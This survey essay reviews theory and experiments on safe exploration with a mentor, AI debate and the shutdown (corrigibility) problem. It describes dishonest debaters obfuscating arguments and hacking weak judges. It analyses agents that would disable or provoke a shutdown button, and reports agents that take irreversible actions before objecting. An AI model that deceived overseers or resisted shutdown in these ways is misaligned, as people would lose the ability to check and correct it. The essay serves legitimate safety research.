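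Such a guarantee allows any particular mistake at least once. If total regret grows like the square root of the number of steps, it comes to 100 over 10,000 steps, an average of 0.01 per step. That is a good result if each mistake loses a sale and a terrible one if each mistake kills a patient. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that the theory usually excludes the second case by assuming that the agent's actions have no lasting effect, that the agent can reverse them, or that somebody resets it at the start of each episode.

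If a mistake can be final, the total risk matters more than the average risk per step. An agent that runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster at each of 10,000 steps survives with probability 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. For a 99% chance of surviving all 10,000 steps, the risk has to be about one in a million per step.

When a mistake can't be undone, an agent can't use trial and error to learn which actions to avoid. If one door leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, an agent that knows nothing else can only guess, and it never gets a second try. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

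### An agent that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study strong asymptotic optimality, a guarantee that looks much weaker than low regret. An agent has this property if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best available from its current situation. An agent stuck in a trap meets this condition, because nothing it could do there would be better.

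Even so, the guarantee is dangerous. The theorem makes one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven: the agent's prospects never approach maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible, meaning that the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities with some fixed chance of bringing it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated".

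The proof is easiest to follow with a delivery robot that passes a canal every day.

1. Suppose the robot never drives into the canal.
2. Imagine a world exactly like the real one, except that the first drive into the canal brings maximal reward forever. A computer could simulate this world, and everything the robot has seen fits it.
3. In the imaginary world, the robot passes up maximal reward every day, so it never comes close to optimal. But the guarantee covers every such world, so the robot must drive in at some point.
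4. The same argument works for a world in which the second drive brings the reward, or the third, and so on. As long as the robot can drive into the canal, it will keep doing so.
5. If each drive destroys it with probability at least 1%, it survives 500 drives with probability at most 0.7%.

Step 3 depends on the No Heaven assumption, because a robot already getting almost the maximum reward would lose almost nothing by passing up the canal. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that only have to be close to optimal on average over time.

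The theorem is a good argument against demanding this kind of optimality, because a sensible agent gives up on some questions. In one of their examples, a Bayesian agent can take a safe action with a reward of 0.5 per step or a risky one that may start to give a reward of 1 per step from some unknown date. It tries the risky action at step 100, gets nothing, and then puts the chance that the action will ever give a reward at only 1 in 103. Another try is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries again, and it won't find out if the rewards start at step 150.

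Being "incapacitated" also need not be as bad as it sounds. An agent with no permission to touch the backups can try every command it has without destroying them. The drawback, as always with shielding, is that the agent can't do anything useful with the backups either.

Current language-model agents don't have this guarantee, and most of them don't change their weights while they work, so the theorem doesn't predict that they will destroy anything. It does show that exploration can't be both thorough and safe when some harms are permanent and the agent has no other source of information.

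### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose its actions. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid in which about a fifth of the squares were permanent traps. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than its mentor. It also earned more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's exploration is safe, but acting on a wrong belief can still lead it to disaster.

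Plaut, Zhu and Russell study what an agent has to assume for a mentor's help to be enough to avoid catastrophe. At each step, their agent sees an input x and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities over all T steps is the chance of avoiding it throughout. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it learns only from the mentor. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout minus the agent's. The goal is for both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to fall to zero as T grows.

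Asking about one input has to be informative about others, so they assume what they call local generalization. Write m(x) for the mentor's action and μ(x, a) for the probability that action a avoids catastrophe. Then for any two inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where L is a constant. Copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is therefore almost as safe as asking again.

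Letting an agent ask a mentor for help does not by itself prevent catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks falls to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1, meaning that it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The result holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

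The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into, say, 10,000 sections, with a coin toss for each to decide which of two actions is safe there. The other action's risk rises from zero at the edges of the section to L/20,000 in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without breaking local generalization. Suppose L is 1 and the agent takes a million steps and asks 1,000 times. It learns about at most 1,000 sections and guesses wrong half the time in the rest. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, and has about a 0.001% chance of avoiding an irreversible mistake. If it asks 10,000 times instead, using 20,000 sections is enough to keep that chance down to about 4%.

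Each action in this example carries only a tiny risk, but the agent fails because those risks add up over a million steps, as in the survival calculation above.

### The assumption that makes the difference

Now suppose the agent knows that the mentor takes one action below some threshold and the other above it, but doesn't know the threshold. It needs to ask the mentor only when an input falls between the highest input it knows is below the threshold and the lowest it knows is above. Over a million random inputs, it will ask fewer than 30 times on average, and it will never take the wrong action.

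Local generalization holds in both examples, but they differ in how many rules the mentor might be following, as measured by VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which every combination of actions matches some possible rule. Threshold rules have VC dimension 1. The coin-toss rules have a VC dimension equal to the number of sections, which must grow with the number of steps for the impossibility proof to work.

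Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent knows a class of finite VC dimension that contains the mentor's rule, and the inputs are random without being too concentrated anywhere, then both the regret and the rate of asking fall to zero. If an opponent picks the inputs, their proof needs the stricter condition of finite Littlestone dimension. Ordinary online learning works under these same conditions, so they conclude that a class of rules that agents can learn when there is no risk of catastrophe can also be learned when there is, if the agent can ask for help. They leave open whether finite VC dimension is always enough when an opponent picks the inputs.

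Their algorithm keeps a weighted set of candidate rules, lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor, and occasionally asks the mentor at random. It also asks whenever it is about to take an action it hasn't seen the mentor take in a similar situation. Learnability limits how many wrong actions the agent takes, and local generalization limits the harm each can do.

The guarantee needs both finite VC dimension and local generalization. Suppose the mentor acts differently only inside one narrow zone, and the agent doesn't know where it is. Rules of this kind have VC dimension 2, but an agent that rarely asks the mentor will probably enter the zone before learning where it is. Local generalization protects the agent because, if the zone has width w, the action the mentor takes just outside the nearest edge is at most Lw/2 riskier than the mentor's action inside the zone.

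The price depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. The regret bound shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, that gives:

| Dimensions | Questions to the mentor | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 370,000 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 |

With ten dimensions, the regret factor reaches 0.01 only after 10⁴² steps. These are upper bounds for one algorithm, and a cleverer agent might ask much less. But even if the rate of asking provably goes to zero, an agent could still ask almost constantly for as long as anyone uses it.

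### Follow-ups

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues adds the requirement that the agent earn a high reward. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and then acts independently, so any reward the agent loses by entering a trap counts against it. Under much the same assumptions, the average reward gap between the agent and the mentor and the rate at which the agent asks for help both fall to zero.

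*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing, for a reward of zero. Its model assumes that acting is beneficial in a familiar situation and that the reward for acting changes by at most L per unit of distance from there. Suppose L is 1 and every input lies 1,000 units from anything familiar. The reward for acting may always be 1 or always be −999, and the agent can learn which only by acting. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that never acts may miss 1,000 points of reward, and an agent that acts once may lose 999. No strategy does well in both cases. If the inputs come from a fixed distribution, however, average regret falls to zero for an agent that acts only near familiar inputs and stops acting where it finds harm.

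Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, replace distance with a different idea of novelty. Their agent learns from experience to expect rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. When something new happens, it can't rule out that every later reward will be −L. Its expected reward drops, and if it drops far enough, a mentor takes over. They prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor. They also prove that, when it acts for itself, it never causes an event before a mentor has, provided a program of K bits can recognise the event and L is at least about 2ᴷ.

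The size of L is a problem because their bound on how often the safety trigger calls a mentor is proportional to L, which is about 10³⁰ for an event that takes 100 bits to recognise. The actual number of calls may be far lower, but they report no experiments. They do acknowledge that no computer can run the agent exactly, that it avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, and that it might build a successor without its constraints.

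### Whether deployed agents meet the conditions

Plaut and colleagues' agent learns about danger only by asking, but a language model has already read a great deal about which actions cause disasters. A deployed agent may therefore need to ask far fewer questions, if it acts on what it has read.

The guarantees are relative to the mentor, though, so an agent that matches a careless mentor is no safer than that mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that lack a nearly always safe mentor. Their mentor demonstrates what to do, which is easier than the task of most human supervisors of AI agents, who must approve or reject proposed commands. Cohen and colleagues note that people may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions because these are complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to recognise them as dangerous. Such a person could demonstrate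 the task safely and still approve a disastrous plan.

Local generalization is doubtful for computer work, where a single word can separate moving a file to the trash from deleting it permanently. Plaut and colleagues address a similar objection about medical scans, where risk might jump when a spot grows from 3 to 3.1 millimetres. They reply that a good description of the situation would place the two cases far apart, and the agent needs only a way to judge how unfamiliar a situation is. But a measure that separates safe from dangerous cases already contains much of the knowledge the agent was supposed to learn from its mentor. *DelegationBench*, a test published in October 2026, examines this with pairs of scenarios that differ in a single feature, such as whether the agent can undo the action.

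Agents are also poor at knowing when to stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, where a small change made it wrong to proceed with one task in each pair. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 were below 50%. Random choice gets at most 25%. Failures include not acting when acting was right, and about half of the tasks asked only for information, so the failure rate is not a rate of disasters. More worryingly, some agents act first and object afterwards. Asked to cancel a flight and rebook, an agent may cancel, find no suitable replacement and then report the problem. Under all of these theorems, a question asked after the irreversible step has no value. Liu and colleagues also found that better general ability did little to improve agents' skill at knowing when to stop.

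Training can help agents recognise such situations. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) taught simulated robots to detect irreversible states, such as having pushed an object off a table, and to call for help if they entered one. This approach works because someone can put the object back.

Software can also make the agent ask, so that it doesn't have to know when to. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents whose users falsely accuse them of mistakes, which often leads them to undo correct work. One remedy was a gate that blocked destructive commands until the agent cited evidence that others could check or the user confirmed a second time. The gate cut this damage by about 72% in tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, although the agents still accepted many of the accusations. Such a gate has the same limits as shielding, and it lets a destructive command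 through if a mistaken user confirms it twice.

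## Debate: a possibility proof and the obstacle it met

Asking people to confirm a command protects them only if they can tell whether the command is a good idea. Debate is a proposal for scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner. Nayebi treats debate as a special case of agreement, but the main theorems about debate concern how hard a question a weak judge can settle with the debaters' help.

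### What two debaters add

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows at most like a fixed power of the question's length. What the judge can settle depends on the help available:

| Help | Example of a question | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Is this list in alphabetical order? | P |
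| One adviser, who hands over evidence for the judge to check | Can 300 guests sit at 30 tables with no two enemies together? | NP |
| Two debaters, who take turns | Can the first player force a win in Go within a fixed number of moves? | PSPACE |

NP contains the questions for which every "yes" answer has evidence, such as a seating plan, that the judge can check quickly. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

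The theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge makes the right answer win if both debaters play optimally. The proof uses the textbook fact that any PSPACE question has the same answer as a question about a game: is there a first move such that, for every reply, there is a next move, and so on, until a simple final check succeeds? The debaters play this game, and the judge does the final check.

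A debate over a long calculation shows how this works. The calculation starts with 3, and each step multiplies by 3 and keeps the last two digits. The values after steps 1 to 8 are 9, 27, 81, 43, 29, 87, 61 and 83. Alice falsely claims that the value after step 8 is 85. Bob disputes it, and the judge makes Alice state the value at the midpoint of whichever stretch Bob challenges.

| Alice's claim | Bob's challenge |
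|---|---|
| After step 4 the value is 43 | The mistake is in steps 5 to 8 |
| After step 6 the value is 95 | The mistake is in steps 5 to 6 |
| After step 5 the value is 29 | The mistake is in step 6 |

The judge multiplies 29 by 3, gets 87 and rules for Bob. Bob can always win like this when Alice's final value is wrong, because in each round he can pick a half that starts with a correct value and ends with a wrong one. If Alice's middle value is correct, he picks the second half, and if it is wrong, he picks the first. If Alice had told the truth from the start, every step would have been correct and Bob would have lost. A debate over a million steps takes 20 rounds, and one over 2¹⁰⁰ steps takes 100.

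*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for any problem debate can decide, the judge needs only on the order of log n queries, where n is the length of the input. For a million-bit input, that is about 20 queries, ignoring constants.

But Bob has to know the correct value in the middle of each stretch. For a calculation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps, he would generally have to carry out about 10³⁰ of them. The theorem therefore assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It also assumes that they play optimally and that the judge is always right about the last small step. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results only as analogies. Their hopes for debate depend on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

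### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people, many of them about physics problems. Barnes and Christiano found several dishonest tactics and changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could say something ambiguous and decide later what it had meant. To prevent this, they introduced cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a saved copy of the debater from earlier in the debate. The copy hasn't seen how the debate continued, so it can't adjust its answer accordingly.

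One tactic defeated them, which they illustrate with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because no smaller prime below some number X divides it and no smaller prime above X does either. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false but can't say which without factoring the number. The dishonest debater can then split either statement into smaller ranges, and the honest one still won't know where to look.

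Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this kind. The physics arguments were harder to recognise. To build one, a debater with a wrong answer picks a supporting claim that sounds reasonable and has about an even chance of being true, then supports that claim with another of the same kind. If the chances are independent, after ten rounds the debater has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of having reached at least one true statement. The opponent knows that the argument fails but doesn't know which step is false.

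Suppose a conclusion needs 1,000 claims to be true, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. If the honest debater challenges a random claim, the judge sees a correct claim 999 times in 1,000. By the 3/n rule, a 95% chance of exposing the flaw would take about 3,000 such debates, more work than checking all 1,000 claims. An honest argument with 1,000 necessary claims looks the same to the judge, because a dishonest critic can always insist there must be a mistake somewhere.

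Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have polynomial computing power, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is NP with a judge who may also toss coins. Debate then loses almost all its advantage over a single adviser. They had also shown that cross-examination extends the original theorem beyond PSPACE to NEXP, but that result, like the original, requires debaters with unlimited computing power.

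Their debates also cast doubt on whether a judge could be precise enough to decide correctly. In one honest argument they mapped, the two sides' estimates for a final claim were never further apart than about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes the need for unlimited computing power by making Alice write out her whole argument. Bob reads it and points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If an argument takes T steps to write and check, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements doesn't depend on T. For an argument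 with a million steps, a person who spent a minute on each would need about eight working years to check them all, but in this debate the person checks only one.

Bob can now go through the whole text, so he can no longer get lost among claims that nobody has examined. This requires a text that people could check in full if they had the time, and that the debaters are able to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains how this requirement can fail. An AI system may reach a conclusion by a short calculation in its own terms, while the version that people could judge is far too long to write out. A doctor who recognises a disease at a glance after seeing thousands of cases is in a similar position.

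The debaters must also predict human judgements very accurately, and people don't always answer the same question the same way. A second theorem allows for this by treating each human answer as random, with some fixed probability of "yes". It also assumes that the argument is K-Lipschitz, meaning that if every such probability shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result shifts by at most K points. The debate then needs on the order of K² human judgements, so it saves work only if K is well below √T.

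For arguments that rest on 10,000 judgements, K varies enormously:

| How the conclusion depends on the judgements | K | K² |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 must be "yes", and each almost certainly is | about 10,000 | 100 million |
| The majority decides, and opinion is evenly split | about 80 | about 6,400 |
| The majority decides, and two thirds say "yes" | about 6 | 36 |

The theorem therefore helps with conclusions that have a comfortable margin, but for a chain of 10,000 necessary steps, it requires more judgements than reading the whole chain would. Even with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol mean collecting about 20 million human answers on the disputed step, though a few thousand would probably be enough.

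### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol meant to keep the short debates of the original proposal without requiring anyone to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how probable each combination of true and false subclaims is. Alice then picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. She gains points in proportion to his error if she is right and loses them if she is wrong. The debate then repeats with that subclaim, and in the last round a human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

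Suppose Alice's conclusion needs ten subclaims to be true, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can consistently say that the conclusion is false and that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. If Alice bets that 90% is too low for some subclaim, she gains nothing on average because that subclaim is true nine times in ten, so Bob beats her obfuscated argument by being honest about his uncertainty.

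But if all ten subclaims are true, a dishonest Bob can give the same numbers. His estimate is then off by 100 percentage points for the conclusion but only 10 for any one subclaim, and Alice can expose only the small error. To prevent this, the theorem assumes stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If all ten subclaims are necessary, ρ is 10. If the conclusion needs only six of them and all ten are true, at least five have to fail before it does, and ρ is 2.

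With d rounds of splitting, the theorem has two halves:

- If Alice can correctly answer every subclaim that comes up and her argument is ρ-stable, honesty earns her at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points on average on almost every question, whatever Bob does.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with a limited amount of extra computing power keeps her average score down to at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η, where c is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a small tolerance.

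Honesty therefore earns a higher reward than lying if η is small enough. The second half doesn't need stability, so an unstable argument can make an honest prover lose but can't help a dishonest one win. The protocol rejects true conclusions whose only feasible arguments are unstable. This excludes ordinary mathematical proofs, in which every step is necessary, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write those in a form a computer can check. The protocol suits conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence. Their example is a drug that most published studies favour. If two thirds of the studies favour it, ρ is 4.

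Stability also determines how much training the debaters need. With three rounds and ten subclaims in each, the full argument has 1,000 final claims. An honest Alice is guaranteed 1/16 of a point if ρ is 2, but only 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. The second signal is too weak to improve on choosing final claims at random.

Stability has been hard to define correctly. An earlier preprint defined it through conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. Three of the present authors found the error and corrected it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead.

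Bob's extra computing power is "limited" only asymptotically. If q is the number of subclaims per round and n the length of the question, the bound for one debate is on the order of q·2^(3q)·n·d³/η² calls to the prover. With q = 10, d = 3, ρ = 2 and η = 1/32, that is about 3 × 10¹⁴ calls for each bit of the question, to avoid checking 1,000 claims. The number of calls per claim avoided falls as arguments get larger only if ρ is below about √q, since 1/η² has to grow like ρ^(2d) while the argument grows like q^d. These are upper bounds, and a better Bob may need far fewer calls. UK AISI lists tighter bounds on the computation among its open problems.

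The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter, so training would have to find him some other way. Because the guarantee is an average over questions, Alice can lie about one question in a million with almost no penalty. Making η small enough to penalise lying at that rate, rather than at a rate of 1%, would multiply the bound on Bob's computation by 10⁸.

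UK AISI's other open problems concern what was lost in the new protocol. Debaters could offer counterarguments in the original version, but Bob can't. The honest prover also has to estimate probabilities accurately to know which subclaim to pursue.

### Human judgement as a black box

The table of classes lists only NP for a single adviser, but that adviser gives the judge evidence once and answers no questions. If the judge can toss coins and ask a series of questions, one untrusted adviser can convince the judge of the correct answer to any question in PSPACE, as Adi Shamir proved in 1992. This makes it less obvious why oversight needs two debaters.

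Shamir's proof turns the question into arithmetic. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x and y" becomes x·y. These formulas give the right results when x and y are 0 or 1, but they can also be evaluated at other numbers, such as x = 7. The judge asks about randomly chosen numbers, which almost certainly exposes a false claim, because two different low-degree polynomials are equal at only a few points.

The method fails if one of the steps is "a person finds this clause fair". A person can judge a clause encoded as zeros and ones, but the method also needs answers for other values, and nobody can judge a clause whose first bit is 7. Complexity theorists model human judgement here as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. A proof relativises if it still holds when everyone can consult any such oracle. Shamir's proof doesn't relativise, but the halving debate does, because its judge only asks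 the oracle questions written in zeros and ones.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, quote AISI's view that a result of this type must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. They still want to remove the second debater, because debate assumes that the two systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful. But a 2025 theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan shows that no single-adviser method works for every calculation that consults a black box. For example, if the result depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is even, one false answer changes the result, so the judge has to check them all.

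Chen and colleagues prove that one adviser is enough if the calculation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small share ε of the box's answers change. The judge then needs on the order of 1/ε checks, or more if later questions depend on earlier answers. For example, if at least 1% of the answers must be false to change the result, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of catching a false one. The full protocol must also establish that the adviser listed the right questions. Chen and colleagues also give a method for boxes that are low-degree polynomials. A database can be put into that form, but there is no reason to think human judgement can.

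They argue that robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes, so a result that a few wrong answers could overturn is of little use. They suggest achieving it by asking a question in several phrasings, or asking several people, and taking the majority answer. This helps with random mistakes but not with mistakes that most people share.

Requiring robustness, stability or a small K excludes roughly the same arguments, those in which one wrong step can overturn the conclusion. Many safety questions involve such arguments, since one overlooked bug can make a program dangerous. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly-efficient debate with similar examples, contracts and laws in which a misplaced comma had led to losses of millions. Of the methods above, only the version with a written-out argument and a perfectly consistent judge covers such cases.

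### What the experiments test

The first experiment, in the 2018 paper, used an image classifier as the judge. The classifier saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and two debaters chose which pixels to reveal. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The experiment is a good test of whether competing debaters select useful evidence, but a weak test of whether lies are harder than refutations, because the debaters could only choose misleading pixels, not invent them.

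Later experiments mostly measure how often a judge reaches the right answer, which bears on the assumption about the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models, on ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to assess. The people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.61% after it (p = 0.028). Their accuracy on related topics went from 50.56% to 58.43%, which the paper reports as transfer of the benefit, but the p-value of 1.0 means this is no evidence of transfer.

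A judge who is wrong 42% of the time is far less reliable than the one in the theorems. If 101 such judges made independent mistakes, their majority verdict would be right about 94% of the time. But judges who watch the same debate are likely to fall for the same arguments, so the real gain would probably be smaller. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) studies one source of shared mistakes, people's prior beliefs. It had people with different views on COVID-19 assess 121 claims. It compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, and concluded that debate helps.

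Results are more mixed when a weaker language model is the judge. In the 2026 experiments on scientific discoveries, the effects ranged from significant improvements to losses of accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also uses weaker language models to judge stronger ones, and concludes that debate helps. It notes that such judges have known biases, such as favouring longer answers or answers in a particular position, which can also affect how they judge debates. The theorems exclude these biases by assuming the judge is always right about the last small step.

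A few studies look at the debaters. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) had models argue both for and against positions they held, with language models as judges. Its finding supports the idea that honesty has an advantage, at least when the debaters have not trained to win from the dishonest side. Training could remove that advantage. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning with AI feedback, cites another 2026 study in which training on debate games made the models' proposals more accurate but also taught them to hack the judge, meaning to win by exploiting its weaknesses. When that happens, the last step of the debate no longer favours the truth.

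None of these measurements shows how common stable arguments are, or whether training leads models to obfuscated ones. Barnes and Christiano's debates remain the most direct evidence on the second question, because their dishonest debaters were skilled people looking for ways to win. A judge's average accuracy on short questions would reveal little about it, since a flaw is hard to find only in a long argument.

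## Shutdown and correction: impossibility theorems and the answers to them

If a judge picks the wrong winner of a debate, people can still limit the damage, provided that the AI system lets them stop or change it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with such corrections. They study a simple case, a button that shuts the system down, and look for a utility function (a score for every outcome) such that an agent maximising its expected score

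1. shuts down if somebody presses the button,
2. has no incentive to prevent the press,
3. has no incentive to cause the press,
4. creates other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands, and
5. otherwise pursues its ordinary task.

They found no function that meets all five requirements.

### Too few points for shutting down, or too many

Suppose the agent gets 10 points for finishing the task, and there is a 50% chance that somebody presses the button first. The agent gets a fixed number of points for shutting down after a press. It can leave the button alone, or give up one point to disable the button or to get somebody to press it. The table shows the agent's expected points.

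| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Get it pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | −1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 19 |

The agent disables the button in the first row and gets it pressed in the last. It leaves the button alone only if shutting down is worth between 8 and 12 points. If manipulation lowers its score by only 0.1 points, this range shrinks to between 9.8 and 10.2. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that an agent will give up some of its score to prevent a press if the payoff for shutting down is low enough, and to cause one if the payoff is high enough. An agent that seeks its own shutdown is also dangerous, because if it can't reach the button, it may deliberately do harm until somebody presses it.

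Designers could choose exactly 10 points in this example, but the right number changes as the agent works. An agent that wins a lottery can then achieve more by carrying on, so it gains a reason to disable the button.

### Making the agent indifferent

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person guarding an AI system with a finger on a detonator. The system could respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, so he proposed making it indifferent to whether they go off. Soares and colleagues apply this idea to the button. If somebody presses it after the agent has taken action a, the agent gets its score for shutting down plus a correction,

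f(a) = E[task score | no press, a] − E[shutdown score | press, a].

The correction makes the two cases equally good on average, whatever the agent does first. The agent therefore shuts down when somebody presses the button, and it won't use any resources just to make a press more or less likely. But the correction causes two other problems.

Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines stop when somebody presses the button would take an extra minute. The agent won't spend that minute, however much damage the machines would do after a shutdown, because the correction compensates it for the damage, and this violates the fourth requirement.

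Suppose the agent will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it does nothing, it expects 5 points. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The expected score without a press is then 10, and the correction makes a press worth 10 as well. So the agent builds the arm, which breaks the third requirement. It would also remove an arm that pressed the button on heads, which breaks the second.

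Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, claims to construct agents that meet all five requirements and a sixth. He also describes an agent that provably meets them all and is still less corrigible than people would like, so the list may be incomplete.

### Thornley's conditions

The philosopher Elliott Thornley looked for the general conditions that lead to this trouble in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), which contains three theorems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates one of them. An agent can prevent a press, leave the button alone or press it, and each choice leads to a press with a different probability. The theorem assumes that:

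- the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available;
- its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C;
- it never objects to a higher chance of the outcome it prefers;
- shifting probability between two outcomes it is indifferent between makes no difference to it;
- it plans by predicting its own later choices;
- it cares about what happens after it manipulates the button, but not about the manipulation itself.

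Such an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects without one, and reliably cause the press if it prefers what it expects after one. Suppose the three choices lead to a press with probability 10%, 50% and 90%. Since the agent doesn't care about the act itself, the choices differ for it only in how likely they make each of the same two outcomes, and it picks the one with the best chance of the outcome it prefers. Together, Thornley's three theorems suggest that such agents will often manipulate the button even when they have to give up something else they value to do so.

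Thorstad objects to the last condition. His dog wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when asked, because its preference depends on whether he has asked. An agent's preferences could likewise depend on whether it has been asked to shut down, since the request is evidence that continuing could be harmful. An agent that cares about human preferences may also see a difference between ignoring a request and never having received one.

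Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't show that an agent would refuse an urgent request to stop. But the request can only change the agent's mind if the agent takes it as evidence of a mistake. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent whose goal is to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and which is unsure what produces it. The agent may conclude that drugs do, and it would then resist being turned off, because it was never uncertain about whether satisfaction was the right goal.

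Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to show that goals opposed to shutdown are common. They treat every reward that fits the agent's training as equally likely. For any such reward that favours shutting down in a new situation, swapping its score for the shutdown state with its score for a state the agent could keep returning to produces a reward that favours carrying on, if the agent is patient enough. With nine states the agent could keep returning to, at most about one reward in ten favours shutting down. Thorstad replies that training also shapes behaviour in new situations, since a model that won't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This is a good reply, because the theorem's result depends on assuming that nothing carries over from training to new situations.

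### Leaving some outcomes unranked

Thornley's theorem applies only to an agent that prefers one of the two outcomes, but indifference between them is hard to maintain. Suppose an agent that likes coins is indifferent between shutting down today with 1 coin and working until Friday for 3. It prefers 4 coins to 3 on Friday, so it must also prefer 4 on Friday to 1 today, and it will resist a shutdown that would prevent it from getting the 4 coins.

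This argument assumes that, given any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, drops that assumption. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. A POST agent prefers 4 coins on Friday to 3 on Friday, but has no preference between either of these and 1 coin today. People's preferences have gaps like this too. Someone torn between two careers will probably still be torn if one of them offers £100 more.

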